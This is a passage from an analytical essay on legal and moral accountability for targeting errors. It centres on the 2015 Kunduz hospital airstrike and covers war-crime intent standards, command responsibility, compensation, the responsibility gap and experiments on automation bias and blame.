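Several other checks could have saved the hospital. It had been on the US no-strike list for a year, and at least 35 people had received its coordinates by email. But the aircraft took off 69 minutes early without the list. A file showing the hospital's location did not reach the aircraft because a data link failed, and the sender never checked that it had arrived. One minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to a headquarters that knew where the hospital was, but nobody acknowledged the message.

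The crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes without seeing a hostile act. They could see that the Afghan convoy the ground commander claimed to be defending was still 9 kilometres from its objective. They repeatedly asked the controller for clarification, but the answers relied on the same second-hand description. They fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes. MSF telephoned the US military 11 minutes into the attack, and the firing continued for another 19 minutes.

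### Discipline without a trial

The inquiry identified 16 service members whose conduct might warrant discipline. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, senior commanders removed an officer from command, issued reprimands, ordered retraining, sent five people out of Afghanistan and had boards review the flight certification of three aircrew. Burns (2016) reported in *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic* that one of those disciplined was a two-star general. Nobody faced a court martial. A nurse who had lost an arm and an eye wanted a trial in Afghanistan, in front of the victims' families.

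Commanders can impose administrative discipline quickly and without proving a crime, but they belong to the organisation that made the mistake. General John Campbell, who led US forces in Afghanistan, brought in investigators from outside the country, though they reported to him. He approved their detailed findings about the strike and rejected several general findings as unrelated to its "proximate cause". He did criticise the system above the crew in his own recommendations, which were that each headquarters should accept the risk of the missions it approved instead of keeping the authority and passing the risk down.

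U.S. Central Command says it chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and there were mitigating factors such as equipment failures. The lack of intent does not fully explain the choice, because US military law also punishes some unintentional killings. Involuntary manslaughter can be based on culpable negligence, and negligent homicide requires only a lack of reasonable care. The investigators concluded that the ground and air commanders should have known the building was a hospital, which comes close to describing negligence.

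A prosecutor would still have struggled to prove that one person's carelessness caused the deaths, because a failed data link, a missing list, an inexperienced controller and a tired ground force had all contributed. This is a reasonable argument against a conviction, but it does not show that the law left senior commanders no choice.

### What a war criminal has to know

General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command when it released the inquiry, said that the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) says this view conflicts with some interpretations of international law. Human Rights Watch's *Pentagon Hospital Attack Report Falls Short* (2016) argues that a serious violation is also a war crime if someone commits it recklessly, which means knowingly disregarding a substantial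 risk.

The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, criminalizes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians or hospitals, and generally requires intent and knowledge. But lawyers disagree about what "intentionally" means. According to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), lawyers in common-law countries usually take it to mean purpose or knowledge, while some trained in civil-law systems define it much more broadly.

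Cox (2020), a retired US Army lawyer, argues in *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* that recklessness should not be enough for criminal liability. One reason to agree is that soldiers knowingly risk civilian lives even in lawful attacks, so a loose standard could turn ordinary combat decisions into crimes. The best reply is that requiring intent rewards people for not finding out, because an officer who never opens an image cannot know what it shows.

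Just Security's *US Government Concludes no “War Crimes” in Kunduz Strike* objects that the inquiry never explains why its long list of errors falls short of recklessness. The evidence about the crew is mixed. The camera operator's question shows that someone saw the risk, but the later statement about "100% certainty", which a trial could have tested, suggests that others no longer did. That would make them negligent rather than reckless.

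The ground commander's position was worse because the inquiry found that he "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by ordering an offensive strike and calling it self-defence. He believed that the Taliban held the building, so this differs from wilfully attacking civilians. But mistaking one building for another only partly excuses him, because the investigators thought it unreasonable to treat even the intended building as a lawful target. He had declared nine people hostile without evidence that any of them was doing anything hostile.

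Sincere automation bias would make recklessness harder to prove, because an analyst who honestly trusts an aid is not knowingly taking a risk. Training could make it easier to prove, because an analyst who had practised with an aid that mistakes clinics for warehouses would struggle to deny knowing about the error.

### Why command responsibility may not reach the commander

Command responsibility is a narrower basis for holding senior officers to account for a bad targeting process than its name suggests. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, commanders are responsible only if they had effective control over the people who committed a crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

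The rule therefore applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. If the Kunduz crew made a mistake that was not a crime, their superiors cannot be criminally liable for failing to prevent it, however badly those superiors had prepared the mission. An error by a decision aid does not trigger the rule either, because software cannot commit a crime. A commander who orders an unlawful attack, however, answers for the order itself.

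The inquiry found that none of the higher headquarters it examined had managed the operation's risks effectively. The air component had rated this mission low risk, and had rated none of the 41 missions that investigators reviewed as high risk. Careless planning of this kind is not a war crime, though it can end a career.

### What states and suppliers owe

A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation if they break international law. A claimant need not prove that any individual had a guilty mind. Just Security's *What the Kunduz Report Gets Right (and Wrong)* welcomes the US admission that its forces had violated the law of armed conflict.

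Someone still has to bring the claim, and the Afghan government was unlikely to do so because it depended on American troops. Individual victims have very few courts to turn to because the main US statutes allowing claims against the government exclude combat. Just Security's *Transparency, Review, and Relief* raised the possibility of judicial review and relief after Kunduz, but the families received "gesture of sympathy" payments of $6,000 for each person killed ($252,000 for 42 deaths) and $3,000 for each person injured.

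Iran secured much more money for the families of Flight 655's victims, in large part because it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting liability. That is about $249,000 each, or roughly 40 times the Kunduz payment before adjusting for inflation.

Families of the airliner's passengers also sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected both claims because they arose from combat. An earlier Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), protects a military supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. A supplier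 that hides a fault loses that defence, but may still escape liability under the combat rule.

Crootof writes that contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. Suppliers still have a commercial reason to be careful, because they want the next contract. This gives the military, but not the victims, a way to pressure them.

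### One strike, five versions

Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example was a clinic. A decision aid flagged it as an ammunition store, an analyst nominated it as a target, a commander approved the strike, and ten patients died. Who is responsible for the deaths depends on facts that the patients' families may never learn.

| What happened before the strike | Analyst | Commander | State | Supplier |
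|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst checked recent images and found nothing wrong | Probably no penalty | Probably no penalty | Perhaps no breach, so payment is voluntary | Depends on what it disclosed |
| The analyst noticed ambulances but nominated the building anyway | Discipline, perhaps a homicide charge; a war crime if recklessness counts | Command responsibility only if the analyst committed a crime and the commander should have known | Probable breach | Probably nothing |
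| The analyst knew it was a clinic | War crime | Command responsibility if the commander knew or should have known and did nothing | Breach | Probably nothing |
| The commander ordered staff to pass every site above a set score, despite a warning that some were clinics | May plead obedience, unless the order was plainly unlawful | Answers for the order; a war crime if recklessness counts | Probable breach | Probably nothing if it gave the warning |
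| The supplier hid tests in which the aid mistook clinics for stores | Probably no penalty | Probably no penalty if the staff checked properly | Depends on whether its own testing was adequate | The government can sue or cancel; the families would probably lose |

In the second version, an analyst who notices the ambulances and proceeds is in more legal danger than one who never opens the image. Criminal law therefore treats the strong form of automation bias more harshly than the weak form. Military discipline can correct this by making it an offence not to look when there was time to do so.

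The fourth version resembles the ordered threshold that Israeli officers described. Blaming the analyst would be a mistake, because the commander made the important decision by choosing the score and what to do about the warning.

A supplier's disclosures can also shift responsibility within the military. If the supplier reported that the aid misread one clinic in ten, but that figure stayed in a procurement file, the officials who fielded the aid without telling analysts have the most to explain. If the military had named a responsible officer, as Britain's JSP 936 requires, that person would at least be easy to identify.

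### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think learning machines create a deeper problem than weak enforcement. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the premise that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes its behaviour after it is built, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can fully foresee. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed for some of its actions.

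Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. If none of them can fairly be held responsible for the death, using the weapon is wrong.

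The usual reply is that commanders and states remain answerable because they chose to use the machine. A commander who fires an inaccurate rocket into a town cannot predict where it will land, but is responsible for taking that risk. The same applies to a commander who adopts an aid knowing that one recommendation in ten is wrong. Sparrow's supporters can answer that taking a risk carries less responsibility than choosing a victim. That is true, but commanders can control the risk they take, and it is serious enough that they should answer for it.

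The gap should also be smaller for decision aids than for the autonomous weapons Sparrow describes, since a person still selects the target. It grows when that person has 20 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence, because they can then be held legally responsible for a decision that had little influence on the outcome.

Kunduz suggests that the philosophical version of the accountability problem matters less than the legal one. The strike involved no machine learning system, and investigators reconstructed the conversation almost line by line, yet nobody was tried. The missing element was proof of a guilty mind, or the will to pursue a lesser charge. An unpredictable decision aid would make a guilty mind harder to prove, but removing AI from targeting would not supply the proof.

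### Blame for the nearest person, or payment without blame

Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and the system's reputation is protected. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

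The reprimand proposed for Patriot's tactical director fits this pattern well. Kunduz fits it only partly, because the discipline reached a general and the crew had real control and could have declined to fire. Still, the person best placed to notice a machine's mistake is often also the easiest to blame for it. The Kunduz inquiry faulted the sensor operators for continuing to shoot, although the clearest warning had come from that position in the crew.

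Crootof accepts that criminal law should not punish people who did not act wilfully, and that existing law does not hold a state responsible unless it commits a wrongful act. These two rules leave what Crootof calls a legal loophole for accidents. Crootof proposes compensating civilians separately. The fullest version of this proposal, in the law review article *War Torts* (2022), would make states pay for harm to civilians in armed conflict whether or not the act that caused it was lawful.

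This would help the families in all five versions of the clinic strike, because they would not need to know what the analyst saw or what the supplier hid. It would also make the body that chose the aid, set the pace and trained the staff pay. The main objection is practical, because states would have to agree to pay for attacks they consider lawful. Another is that a force could come to treat the payments as an acceptable expense, since at $6,000 a death, carefully reviewing target folders might cost it more than its mistakes do. The amount would have to be much higher to change how a force plans, and some people would still reasonably want a trial.

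### Does being answerable make people check?

Holding people accountable could also prevent errors. The best-known test of this is *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students performed a simulated flight task with an aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong directions. The experimenters held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for their response time or a tracking task. They did not hold the rest accountable for any of these.

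People held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking did not have that benefit. This matters for a targeting staff whose commander asks each morning how many targets it has produced, because the question makes the staff accountable for quantity rather than accuracy.

An earlier experiment, by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues in 1998, was less encouraging. Telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Airline pilots already know they will have to explain a crash, so a researcher's instruction may add little. Military officers are probably more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

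The response to Kunduz suggests that an inquiry can change procedures before anyone is punished. By 28 October, less than four weeks after the strike, two headquarters had added the no-strike list to their process for approving missions. Campbell did not approve the final report until 21 November. Votel later said that the military now required aircraft to carry the list in their onboard systems before take-off. These changes sensibly addressed the fault that investigators had found, but they would not have saved the school in Minab, where the official entry itself was wrong.

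### When overriding the aid is the riskier choice

Accountability can also encourage people to follow an AI's advice. In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not improve their judgement of the physician to a comparable degree.

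A 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a larger penalty for disagreeing with the AI. More than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain case, about half sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with almost three quarters when the AI had found it. Telling jurors how often the AI's alarms were false reduced the penalty. Jurors in real trials hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate with each other, so these percentages are a rough guide at best. But a radiologist who read them would have a reason to report whatever the AI flagged.

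The same incentive can operate on a targeting staff. Suppose an officer thinks a recommended strike has probability *p* of being wrong. Approving a wrong strike brings blame *F*, and rejecting a sound one brings blame *R*. An officer who cares only about avoiding blame rejects the strike when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, or

*p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *F*).

| How the force assigns blame | The officer rejects a strike when the chance of error exceeds |
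|---|---|
| Four times as much for a wrong strike | 20% |
| The same for both mistakes | 50% |
| Three times as much for a wrong rejection | 75% |

A force that considers a wrong strike four times as bad as a missed target should want the first rule. Under the third, the officer approves a strike that seems 70% likely to be wrong. The officer does this without trusting the aid, though an outsider might call it automation bias. Teaching the officer more about the aid's failures would achieve little, because the officer would still face a penalty for acting on that knowledge.

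Officers respond to the blame they expect, which depends on whether their mistakes are discovered. If the force discovers only one wrong strike in five but every wrong rejection, the threshold under the four-to-one penalty in the first row rises from 20% to 56%. A force that seldom investigates civilian deaths therefore encourages deference even if its written penalties favour caution.

Fear of blame could also make officers less willing to follow a recommendation to strike, because people tend to condemn harmful action more than harmful inaction. A wrong strike is an action, whereas a radiologist who overrides an AI's alarm has failed to act. Officers in a peacetime headquarters probably weigh the risk of a wrong strike against that of a missed target differently from a staff whose troops are under rocket fire. None of these experiments tested soldiers choosing targets, so it is uncertain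 whether blame would make officers more or less likely to follow the AI.

Armed forces can weaken both fears by judging how an officer reached a decision, not only how it turned out. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability research found that people think most carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they do not know. For a targeting staff, a reviewer with no stake in the number of strikes would assess a sample of approvals and rejections using the evidence available at the time. At Kunduz, that reviewer would have credited the camera operator for questioning the target and asked the navigator why the troops on the ground never received the second reading.
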